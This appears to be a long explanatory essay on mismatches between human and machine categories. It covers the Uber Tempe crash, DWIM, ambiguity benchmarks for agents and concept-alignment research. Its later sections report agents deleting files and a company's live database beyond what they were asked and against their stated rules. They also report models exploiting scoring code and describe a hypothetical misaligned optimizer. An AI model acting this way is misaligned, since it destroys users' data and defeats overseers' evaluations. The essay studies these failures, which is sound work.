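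Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, found that π0 handled new objects well on a real two-armed robot. It put a sponge in a pot in 83% of runs under familiar conditions, and succeeded in 73% of runs with unfamiliar objects, such as a toy donut, in new positions.

They also sorted the failures by cause. OpenVLA-OFT and another model, RDT-1B, usually moved the gripper to roughly the right place but often missed the sponge by less than a centimetre, which is a control error. In another failure, the instruction "put sponge in pot" started the routine for cleaning a dish. Both routines use the sponge, so the error was probably in selecting the task from the rest of the instruction, not in the category "sponge".

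None of these studies tested a robot model released in 2026, so their success rates may be out of date. But when a scene is paired with only one instruction, even a newer model doesn't need the words to choose the right action. Developers can check for this problem by changing the instruction while keeping the objects on the table the same.

### The crash in Tempe

A machine that receives no verbal instruction can still act on the wrong category. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined how the car's software had classified her.

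The software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it then used the label to assign the object a goal. If it labeled an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle or bicycle, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labeled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

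The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. But whenever the label changed, it stopped using those positions and started again. The woman was crossing from left to right in front of the car, and her label changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
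| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

Each time the software relabeled her, it treated her as stationary again. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict her movement, it predicted that she would move along the left lane, because that was where vehicles and bicycles were supposed to go. Up to 2.5 seconds before impact, it had not predicted that she would cross into the car's lane.

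*Blind Spot*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the woman as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. It then identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. Smart Cities Dive reported that the software recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

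By then the car could not stop in time. It had been travelling at 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the car would travel about 26 metres before reaching full braking and another 16 before stopping, 42 metres in total. It was about 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then could still have prevented the crash, but at 1.2 seconds it was only about 24 metres away.

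The design had a "pedestrian" category but none for a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and it gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Smart Cities Dive summarized this by saying that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers. The NTSB's account is a little more favorable to the design, because the software could predict a pedestrian's path from their speed if it kept labeling them as a pedestrian, but it never gave the woman that label.

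The software put the woman in the wrong categories, perhaps partly because a person pushing a bicycle shares features with both a pedestrian and a cyclist. It also relied too much on the category, discarding her earlier positions each time the label changed. If it had kept them, it could have detected that she was moving toward the car's lane without classifying her. Uber later changed the software to use an object's earlier positions.

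### What else went wrong

The classification error was only one of several failures. Once the software recognized an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the person in the driver's seat to take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact. These control faults would have mattered even if the software had identified the woman correctly but too late.

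The car also had less backup than an ordinary Volvo of the same model. The NTSB found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber had turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to automated systems. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each test car to one. The NTSB also found that the pedestrian contributed to the crash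 by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, as did Arizona by not supervising the testing of automated vehicles closely enough.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At 45 miles per hour, the car would have had about 80 metres to stop, nearly twice the distance it needed.

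## Errors in language systems

Software that guesses what its user meant is much older than language models. Around 1970, the programmer Warren Teitelman added a feature called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", to a system for writing Lisp programs. (Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* gives 1970, but Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968.) An earlier system had stopped his program with a message that he had misspelled DIMENSION. He thought that if the system could detect the misspelling, it should have corrected the word and continued.

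DWIM ran whenever a program used a name the system did not recognize. It compared the name with a list of names that suited the context. If the closest match differed only by a typing error, such as a doubled letter, DWIM substituted it, printed a note and let the program continue. If the match was less close, DWIM asked the user to approve it, and if the user did not reply, it accepted or rejected the match according to how close it was.

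### When DWIM guessed wrong

*DWIM tries to interpret type-in as edit commands* (Sannella, 1984), a bug report from Xerox, describes what happened when a user typed "↑" by itself and pressed return. He expected an error because the symbol had no value, but DWIM turned it into other commands and opened an editor on stored data about the word "if". Masinter, the developer who investigated, blamed old code that tried to catch editing commands typed in the wrong place. That code had been dubious when the system had only one editor, and a newer editor had made it plainly wrong. Masinter removed it, saying that its guess was now wrong far more often than right and that DWIM had to change whenever the system around it did.

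DWIM could also rewrite a program by mistake. Medley for the Novice's *Medley Forgiveness* warns that DWIM might interpret an unrecognized name such as MY-FUNCTION as an instruction to subtract FUNCTION from MY, and change the user's code to match.

The *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual argues that such mistakes did no harm, because the program had already hit an error that would have required the user to step in, and the user could undo the change. It allows one exception, a correction that starts a destructive command before the user can interrupt it, but says this had not yet happened.

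The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes an accident in its entry *DWIM*. Someone at Xerox typed "delete *$" to remove backup files, whose names ended in "$". There were none, so DWIM interpreted the command as "delete *" and began deleting everything on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files. The entry gives no date or source, so the story may not be true, but the developers had conceded that this kind of accident was possible.

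### One command, 32 combinations

DWIM mostly repaired spelling, but a language model often receives a correctly spelled sentence with several possible meanings. Suppose the supervisor has asked her four cousins which family files they would like, then tells the assistant on her computer, "Delete the old records and photos if all the cousins don't want them."

| Source of the problem | Words | One reading | Another reading |
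|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | "records" | Delete family documents | Delete music albums |
| Sentence structure | "old records and photos" | Delete only the old photos | Delete photos of any age |
| Scope | "all the cousins don't" | Delete if no cousin wants them | Delete if even one cousin doesn't |
| Reference | "them" | Check who wants the records or photos | Check only who wants the photos |
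| Omitted detail | (nothing about how) | Move the files to the recycle bin | Erase them permanently |

The first four rows show ambiguities. The last shows underspecification, and "old" is also vague. Each row has two options, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

Suppose one cousin asked for all the records, of both kinds, and nobody asked for the photos. The assistant then keeps everything only if it reads the condition as "no cousin wants the records or photos". The other three combinations of scope and reference lead it to delete files, which accounts for 24 of the 32 cases. It deletes them permanently in 12 of those cases, and 6 of those 12 include recent photos. If she has 40 old records of either kind, 300 old photos and 700 recent ones, the assistant deletes 340 files if it applies "old" to both records and photos, and 1,040 if it applies "old" only to records.

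A misread instruction can be harder to spot when it causes no visible loss. *ConDABench* (2025), a test of data analysis, gives the example of a user who asks for an "efficiency ratio" without defining it. The model divides output by input, but the user had a different formula in mind. The result looks plausible, so the user may never notice that the model used another formula.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models in a building task that involved phrases such as "the previous one". People rarely asked about an ambiguous reference immediately, although they sometimes had to ask later. The models sometimes asked about such references.

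### Inside the model

Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, studied how a network internally processes ambiguous and general words. They invented words and substituted them for real ones in a collection of recipes and another of children's stories. "Structalade" replaced both "structure" and "marmalade", so it had two unrelated meanings. "Papango" replaced both "papaya" and "mango", so it was a general word covering both fruits. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 50 versions of the texts, with up to 50 invented words in each.

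When the invented words replaced the originals completely, the models predicted text better overall because they had a smaller vocabulary to learn. But they did worse on passages with ambiguous words than on other passages, a problem that general words did not cause.

To find out whether the models settled on a meaning, Regneri and colleagues compared the internal activity for "This is another structalade, like the other one" with that for the same sentence ending in "the other marmalade". The hint "marmalade" moved the activity in the middle layers toward the pattern for that word. A similar hint had no effect on general words such as "papango". The models apparently settled on one meaning for the ambiguous words but did not narrow the general ones. Mangoes and papayas may be too alike for this measurement to separate, or a model may not narrow a word's meaning when doing so would not change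 the text that follows.

An agent that has to act can't leave the choice open in this way, because it must pick up one fruit or delete one file. The ambiguous words also leaned toward the more common of their two meanings when the sentence didn't make clear which was meant. But the models were tiny and never followed commands, so the study is only indirect evidence about how an assistant would interpret "records".

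### "Give me a lack answer"

A word can also affect a model in a way that people would not expect from its meaning. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word, here called X, to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they adjusted only the numbers for X. The 2,100 training examples were questions followed by "Give me an X answer", with replies of about one sentence. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, but after training, asking for an X answer reduced the average to about two.

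Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for ten synonyms of X. The list included "absence", "no" and "lack", none of which normally means "in one sentence". When they replaced X with "lack" and asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had never learned X, also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

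The Gemini result suggests that the link between "lack" and brevity was not just a side effect of training X. But the baseline had no added request, so some of the drop may come from asking for any oddly described answer. "Lack" was also an unusually good case. Across seven trained words, the first synonym Gemma offered produced only 25% of the intended change on average, while Gemma's longer descriptions produced 83%.

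A supervisor could use the same substitution to check a model's definition of any word. If the model defines "fork" as "a handle with prongs", she can repeat the order with the definition in place of the word and see whether the robot does the same thing. She would also need to test the word in the kind of instruction she plans to use, because a model could use "lack" normally in conversation and still shorten its answer when the word appears in a request.

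### How often models ask

Early ambiguity tests mostly used standalone questions. CAmbigNQ (2023) and CLAMBER (2024), for example, tested whether models could detect an ambiguous question and write a clarifying question. Newer tests also give a model tools and record what it does with an incomplete instruction.

Language models may have more trouble pointing out ambiguity than recognizing it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often tell that a question was ambiguous when asked to judge it, but rarely mentioned the ambiguity unprompted. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) partly blames training that favors a single confident interpretation and penalizes hedging.

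Some models are much more likely than others to ask about unclear instructions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 underspecified office tasks with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions and Claude halfway through, which could be too late if the agent has already deleted something. All three models have since had successors. *ClarEval* (2026) tells coding agents to ask about anything ambiguous, so it is a better test of whether they can ask useful questions than of whether they would ask unprompted.

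*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and kept to its rules.

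| What the instructions left open | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

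The last row is the most worrying for a supervisor, because the agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, and their finished work may not show that they broke a rule. It is also the harshest test, because nobody had told the agents the rule. Asking might have revealed it, but Huang and colleagues never answered questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed too.

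Agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of the underspecified runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. Assuming the agents that asked would have succeeded at the usual rate of 76.5%, the smaller increase implies that they asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing rules.

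GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on tasks with complete instructions but the lowest average success rates on tasks with incomplete ones.

### Guessing which one

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents acted on the wrong object or did more than the instruction required. They worded each of 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting an outdated copy of some code, in 32 ways. The files and the correct action stayed the same for every wording of a job, and the agents could act without approval. The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness. The models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are less capable than today's leading ones.

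Depending on the combination, the agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Among runs in which they acted at all, the share was 55.8% to 67.8%. (The paper's abstract gives this second range as if it applied to all runs.)

The description of the object made the most difference. When an order named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agents acted were correct and went no further than necessary. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", 8.6% were. The agents usually picked something plausible from what they found on the computer. The possible damage hardly affected how often they acted, which was in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread to shared systems.

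How often an agent asked for clarification depended on the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness but only 10.5% in another harness, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Agents asked more often as the object of the instruction became less certain, but the rate did not rise steadily as the intended action became less certain. Ji and colleagues think this is because an agent that finds three old files has an obvious question to ask, but an agent given a vague purpose does not.

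### Deleted files

Real agents have destroyed data in similar circumstances. In November 2025, a developer asked Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, to clear a project's cache of temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the tool ran a command that deleted his entire D: drive, and he could recover little of the data. Notebookcheck reports that he was using "turbo mode", in which the tool acts without user confirmation.

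TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted command, but the published facts don't establish that. The tool may have understood "clear the cache" and then written the wrong location into the command, which would be an error in carrying out the instruction rather than in interpreting it. Google said it was investigating.

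A case from September 2026 looks much more like a category mismatch. A developer told Claude Code to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the test copy contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to files stored elsewhere, in this case the originals. While clearing out the test copy, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted 48,218 original files in under two minutes. Emptying an ordinary folder this way would have been correct, so the error appears only when a folder is a junction. The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details are uncertain.

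In other cases, an agent may understand a limit and ignore it. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent was trying to fix a login problem and decided to delete a storage volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. The command also destroyed the backups, and the newest usable copy was three months old.

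The agent's guess about the test system was wrong about what the command would do. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that it listed its safety rules afterwards and admitted breaking them. If the agent had recognized beforehand that those rules covered the deletion, a clearer definition of "test system" would not have been enough to make it safe.

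However, one of the rules the agent quoted banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent might have taken the ban to cover only git, in which case this part of the failure was a narrow reading of the rule. Its confession doesn't show whether this happened, because a model can write a convincing explanation whatever caused the error. A better test would be to ask the same model, in a fresh session with the same rules, whether it may delete a storage volume. If it consistently answers no but still deletes volumes when given the chance, the problem is probably not how it reads the rule.

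## How far human and machine categories agree

Researchers can look for differences between human and machine categories by asking people and AI systems the same questions. That way, they may find a difference before it leads to a mistake, such as a robot bringing a spoon instead of a fork. How well the answers agree depends heavily on the question. For example, a language model can agree well with people when it rates a word on a scale but poorly when it lists associations with the word.

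### Which one doesn't belong

One common way to compare human and machine categories is the odd-one-out test. A person looks at three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the other two, which implies that those two seem most alike to her. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applied the same test to neural networks. A program compares the lists of numbers that a network produces for the three pictures, finds the two most similar and takes the third as the odd one out. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is how often this matches the person's choice, and guessing would give 33%.

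People do not always choose the same picture, so researchers turn similarities into probabilities. If s_ij is the similarity between items i and j, and k is the third item, then i and j stay together with probability

exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

Suppose the items are a fork, a spoon and a rake. The supervisor's similarities are 0.8 for fork and spoon, 0.6 for fork and rake, and 0.1 for spoon and rake. Their exponentials are 2.226, 1.822 and 1.105, which add up to 5.153, so the probability of grouping the fork with the spoon is 2.226/5.153, or 0.43. A robot that judges similarity by shape could have the first two values swapped, with 0.6 for fork and spoon and 0.8 for fork and rake.

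| Odd one out | Similarity of the other two (supervisor) | Probability | Similarity of the other two (robot) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rake | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Spoon | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Fork | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.21 |

A few answers would not reveal this difference, because two people with the supervisor's probabilities would pick the same item 36% of the time, and either would agree with the robot 35% of the time. The difference is much easier to detect when similarity has a stronger effect on the choice. If every similarity is first divided by 0.1, the probability of 0.43 rises to 0.88, and the two rates of agreement become 79% and 21%. Researchers call this divisor the temperature and tune it to the data.

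### Realigning vision models

In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a method in *Nature* for bringing vision models' similarity judgments closer to people's. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, illustrate the mismatch with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background color.

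*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers with those of 473 people on three kinds of question. Some questions compared broadly different things, some compared things within one category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. The table shows how often models chose the same picture as most people, with the range across models.

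| Kind of question | Models before realignment | Models after realignment | One person compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before realignment, the models did best on comparisons at category boundaries and worst on broad comparisons, where one image classifier barely beat guessing. This need not conflict with the tendency of networks to learn broad distinctions first, because Saxe and colleagues' network learned features that whole groups shared, whereas a label such as "poodle" doesn't indicate that poodles and trout are both animals. This explanation is also consistent with the finding that networks trained on broad categories match human judgments better.

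DeepMind already had millions of human odd-one-out answers, from a collection called THINGS, but they covered only 1,854 objects. A large network trained directly on so few pictures soon fits them too closely and loses skills it had before. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore left a pretrained model unchanged and learned only a simple transformation of its output. If x is the model's list of numbers for a picture, the new list is

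x′ = Wx + b

where W and b are the only numbers that training adjusts. The transformed model, called the teacher, chose the same odd one out as people in 61.7% of THINGS questions. Human inconsistency limits any model to about 67%.

The teacher then answered millions of new questions about a million other pictures. Each question combined two pictures from one cluster of similar pictures with a third from a different cluster. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained other models, called students, to reproduce the teacher's three probabilities as well as its choices. If the teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, the error on one question is

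Σ p log(p/q)

which is zero when the two sets match. With the supervisor as teacher and the robot as student, the error for fork, spoon and rake would be 0.016. A further penalty kept the students close to their original weights, so that they would not forget what they had learned.

The student models improved most on broad comparisons, where they scored higher than people, who scored 62%. A model can outscore people without judging more like a human than they do. If 60% of people leave out the rake, a model that always leaves it out matches the majority every time, while people match it 60% of the time on average.

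The realigned models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared how evenly a model spread its three probabilities with how long people took to answer. On broad comparisons, the correlation rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. A robot with this kind of uncertainty would be more likely to hesitate over a spork when its supervisor would.

Realignment also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where models learned new classes from one labeled picture each. On photographs that people recognize but models tend to misclassify, it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points. Before realignment, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their color, texture or background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals, which helps if a lizard is the model's only labeled example of an animal.

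Realignment might not stop the robot from bringing a spoon, since people also find forks and spoons similar. The method also gives each pair of objects a single similarity regardless of purpose, although someone working in a garden might group the fork with the rake. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context and that judgments may differ between individuals and cultures.

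Training on language as well as pictures did not produce the same agreement. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have both since had successors, did about as well as the better vision models had before realignment, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the students.

### What a word brings to mind

Pictures help little with abstract words such as "justice". In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared people with 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model then sorted the answers into four kinds: things people sense or do, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and associations between words.

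The models listed far more word associations and far fewer feelings than people did. Their overall share of answers about sensing and doing was close to the human share, but they gave those answers for different words than people. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between the models' share and the human share across the words for each kind of answer. A correlation of 1 means the two shares rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

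| Task | Words | Best model | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| List properties, first experiment | 293 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List properties, second experiment | 236 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate words on 14 scales | 751 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The gap in the first two rows is somewhat less striking than it looks. The human figures compare group averages, and one person's list would probably agree less well with those averages. The people in the first experiment had also responded to German words, while the models received English translations. But the gap was nearly as large in the second experiment, which used different words and sorted the answers differently. The sorting model doesn't explain the result either, because replacing it with human coders changed the correlations by only about 0.01 on average.

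In the last row, the models rated how strongly they related each word to something named in the question, such as color, emotion or morality. Larger models did better on these ratings but not reliably better at listing properties. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can work out these aspects of meaning when a question names them, but do not use them as people do when answering freely.

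People and language models can disagree about concrete words too. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used 187 concrete Italian words to compare how the two divide categories into narrower ones, such as "bear" into "grizzly bear". Agreement was low overall and differed greatly between subject areas.

### Is an olive a vehicle?

Most tests of categories use questions about likely members, such as whether a car is a vehicle. A language model may answer these correctly by repeating common statements from its training text. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) also asked about implausible members, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. They took objects from a classic study by the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, paired each with its own category and the wrong ones, and compared the models'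 answers with people's.

Some models put "words" in categories such as "vehicles" and "clothing", although no common meaning of "vehicle" includes words. They also called several vegetables fruit and counted objects from other categories as weapons. Calling a vegetable a fruit may be less of a mistake than it seems, because the models may have used the botanical meaning of "fruit", which includes cucumbers, instead of the culinary one. Some of the weapon answers may be borderline cases, since many ordinary objects can serve as weapons.

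Rane and colleagues report that such errors can also cause unsafe behavior. For instance, if a robot must keep weapons away from children, whether it hands a child a fork depends on whether it classifies forks as weapons.

A test can miss many errors if it leaves out pairs of objects and categories that are unlikely to match. Suppose there are six categories with 20 objects each. That gives 120 questions about whether an object belongs to its own category, and 600 about whether it belongs to one of the other five. A model could answer all 120 correctly and still put 30 objects in a second, wrong category. Even on a test with all 720 questions, this model would score 96%.

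### Similar judgments, different boundaries

A model's average can match people's even when the two differ on every word. Suppose that 60% of what people list for "art" and 20% of what they list for "theory" concerns the senses, and that the model's figures are 20% for "art" and 60% for "theory". The average is 40% for both people and the model.

Ratings can also correlate perfectly when the raters draw a category's boundary in different places. Suppose the supervisor and the robot rate how fork-like things are, and both give 1.0 to a dinner fork, 0.9 to a plastic fork, 0.5 to a spork and 0.1 to a spoon. Their ratings have a correlation of 1. But if the supervisor calls something a fork only above 0.6 and the robot does so above 0.4, they disagree about whether the spork is a fork.

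Two people can also put the same things in a category but disagree about which are the best examples. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people classify atypical members, such as penguins among birds, more slowly and less accurately than typical ones. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues compare language models with typicality ratings that Rosch published in the 1970s, including ratings of 552 items in ten categories. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), they found that language models broadly reproduce the boundaries of human categories but not the finer differences in how typical their members are.

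That helps the kitchen robot more than a close match in typicality would, because it has to decide what counts as a fork, not which fork is the best example. Broad agreement still allows errors at the edge of the category. Suppose the supervisor and the robot each count 20 of 200 objects as forks, and 16 of these are the same. They agree about 192 objects, or 96%, but if the only "forks" the robot finds in the drawer are the four that the supervisor doesn't count, everything it brings will be wrong.

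### Smiles and molecules

People disagree about whether learners will come to share human categories as they become more capable. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any person) would not mistake those for human expressions.

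Yudkowsky's response in *Magical Categories* (2008) begins with the problem of confounds. Suppose the training data contain three smiles, along with frowns, cats, a boat and a car labeled as "not smiles". A category that includes molecular smiley faces fits these labels just as well as one that excludes them. The machine's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

The points so far apply to forks as much as to smiles, but Yudkowsky adds that the boundary of "smile" also depends on what people want. Hibbard rejects the molecular face as a smile because he does not want a machine to make more of them, but someone sorting paintings would readily say that the Mona Lisa smiles, although she is only paint. Yudkowsky calls "smile" an unnatural category, meaning that its boundary depends sensitively on complicated human values.

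Examples cannot teach a consideration that played no part in labeling them. Yudkowsky imagines showing an AI pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. These pictures would not help it decide whether turning off the life support of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged patient, was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so no label would have depended on whether such a patient counts as alive.

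### Categories that any learner might find

John Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) gives a reason to expect more agreement. A 50-gram steel fork contains about 5 × 10²³ atoms, but a learner needs only a few facts to predict its effects on the rest of the kitchen, such as its position, weight, stiffness and shape. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the physical world can be summarized this briefly, that human concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same ones.

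If this is right, a capable learner would probably form a category close to "fork" even if no one taught it the word. The supervisor would only have to make clear which of its categories she meant. Such categories might also survive a change of ontology. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists later work by Wentworth and David Lorell on summaries that stay the same across ontologies. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that science would not work as it does unless something like this were often true.

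A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objects that there may be more than one useful summary of the same thing. Competing schools of science, for example, describe the same phenomenon in different ways. "Cutlery", "utensil with tines" and "handle with prongs" are all useful categories in a kitchen, so a robot could learn all three and still attach the word "fork" to the wrong one.

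DeepMind's results support a weak form of the hypothesis. After a simple transformation of the numbers a pretrained model produced, the teacher predicted human similarity judgments almost as well as their inconsistency allows. Those numbers must therefore have already held much of the information about human similarity, although some of it may have come from the human-written captions in the model's training data. But models trained in different ways organized pictures quite differently before realignment, which is evidence against the idea that learners converge on one arrangement without help.

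In *The Grounding Gap*, language models' lists of properties agreed much better with each other than with people's lists, so the models had converged on a pattern different from the human one. Their shared training on internet text could explain this. The result is weak evidence about physical objects, because the experiments concerned abstract words and free associations.

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree less than these positions suggest. Wentworth's claim is mainly about the things that human values refer to, such as people, trees and faces. He is less certain that the values themselves are natural in this sense. A learner might easily find the category of happy-looking faces but have much more trouble finding the category of "smiles worth having more of".

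### Having a category and acting on it

Some critics think that language models have proved Yudkowsky wrong. One asked a language model the question about molecular smiley faces and reported that it answered correctly. The critic added that arguments based on the number of possible categories are too pessimistic about inductive bias. Astronomically many categories still fit a language model's training data, but the model's inductive bias and its data have often led it to the one people use.

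A model's correct answer about molecular smiley faces is weak evidence by itself, because the essay has been online since 2008 and models have probably trained on discussions of it. Rane and colleagues chose unlikely questions to avoid this problem. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of text in which people argue about borderline cases, which is far more informative than the labeled faces in Hibbard's proposal. The models' success is therefore better evidence that such categories can be learned from human text than that they can be learned from a modest set of photographs.

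Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that an AI can represent a human category without acting on it. A robot that mistakes a spoon for a fork will make bad predictions about using it on a salad, and further learning can correct the mistake. Prediction errors don't correct a goal in the same way, because an agent that wants the wrong thing can still predict the world perfectly well. *Magical Categories* ends with a machine that has exactly the right category of human smiles but, once it is powerful enough, wires people's faces into permanent smiles and makes copies of them.

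Some evidence from real systems supports this reply. METR caught models exploiting its scoring code even though they could tell that users did not want this. *The Grounding Gap* found a milder case, in which models could rate a word's connection with emotion when asked but seldom mentioned emotion unprompted. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found patterns inside language models that separate possible, impossible and nonsensical events, although earlier studies had questioned whether models could tell these apart. But listing properties and judging sentences are very different tasks from pursuing a goal.

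The critics answer that developers do get models to act on the categories they have learned. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett discusses whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should think alignment is easier than they once did, given that GPT-4 seems to follow directions and act within moral constraints fairly well. He argues that people can now specify human values to a machine much more easily than before, and stresses that he is not accusing Yudkowsky and his colleagues of having expected AIs to misunderstand those values.

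In the kitchen example, this would mean teaching the robot the command only after it can tell forks from spoons. Another version of the answer is that a model cannot reliably earn high ratings from people without learning what they like, which is harder than learning what makes them smile.

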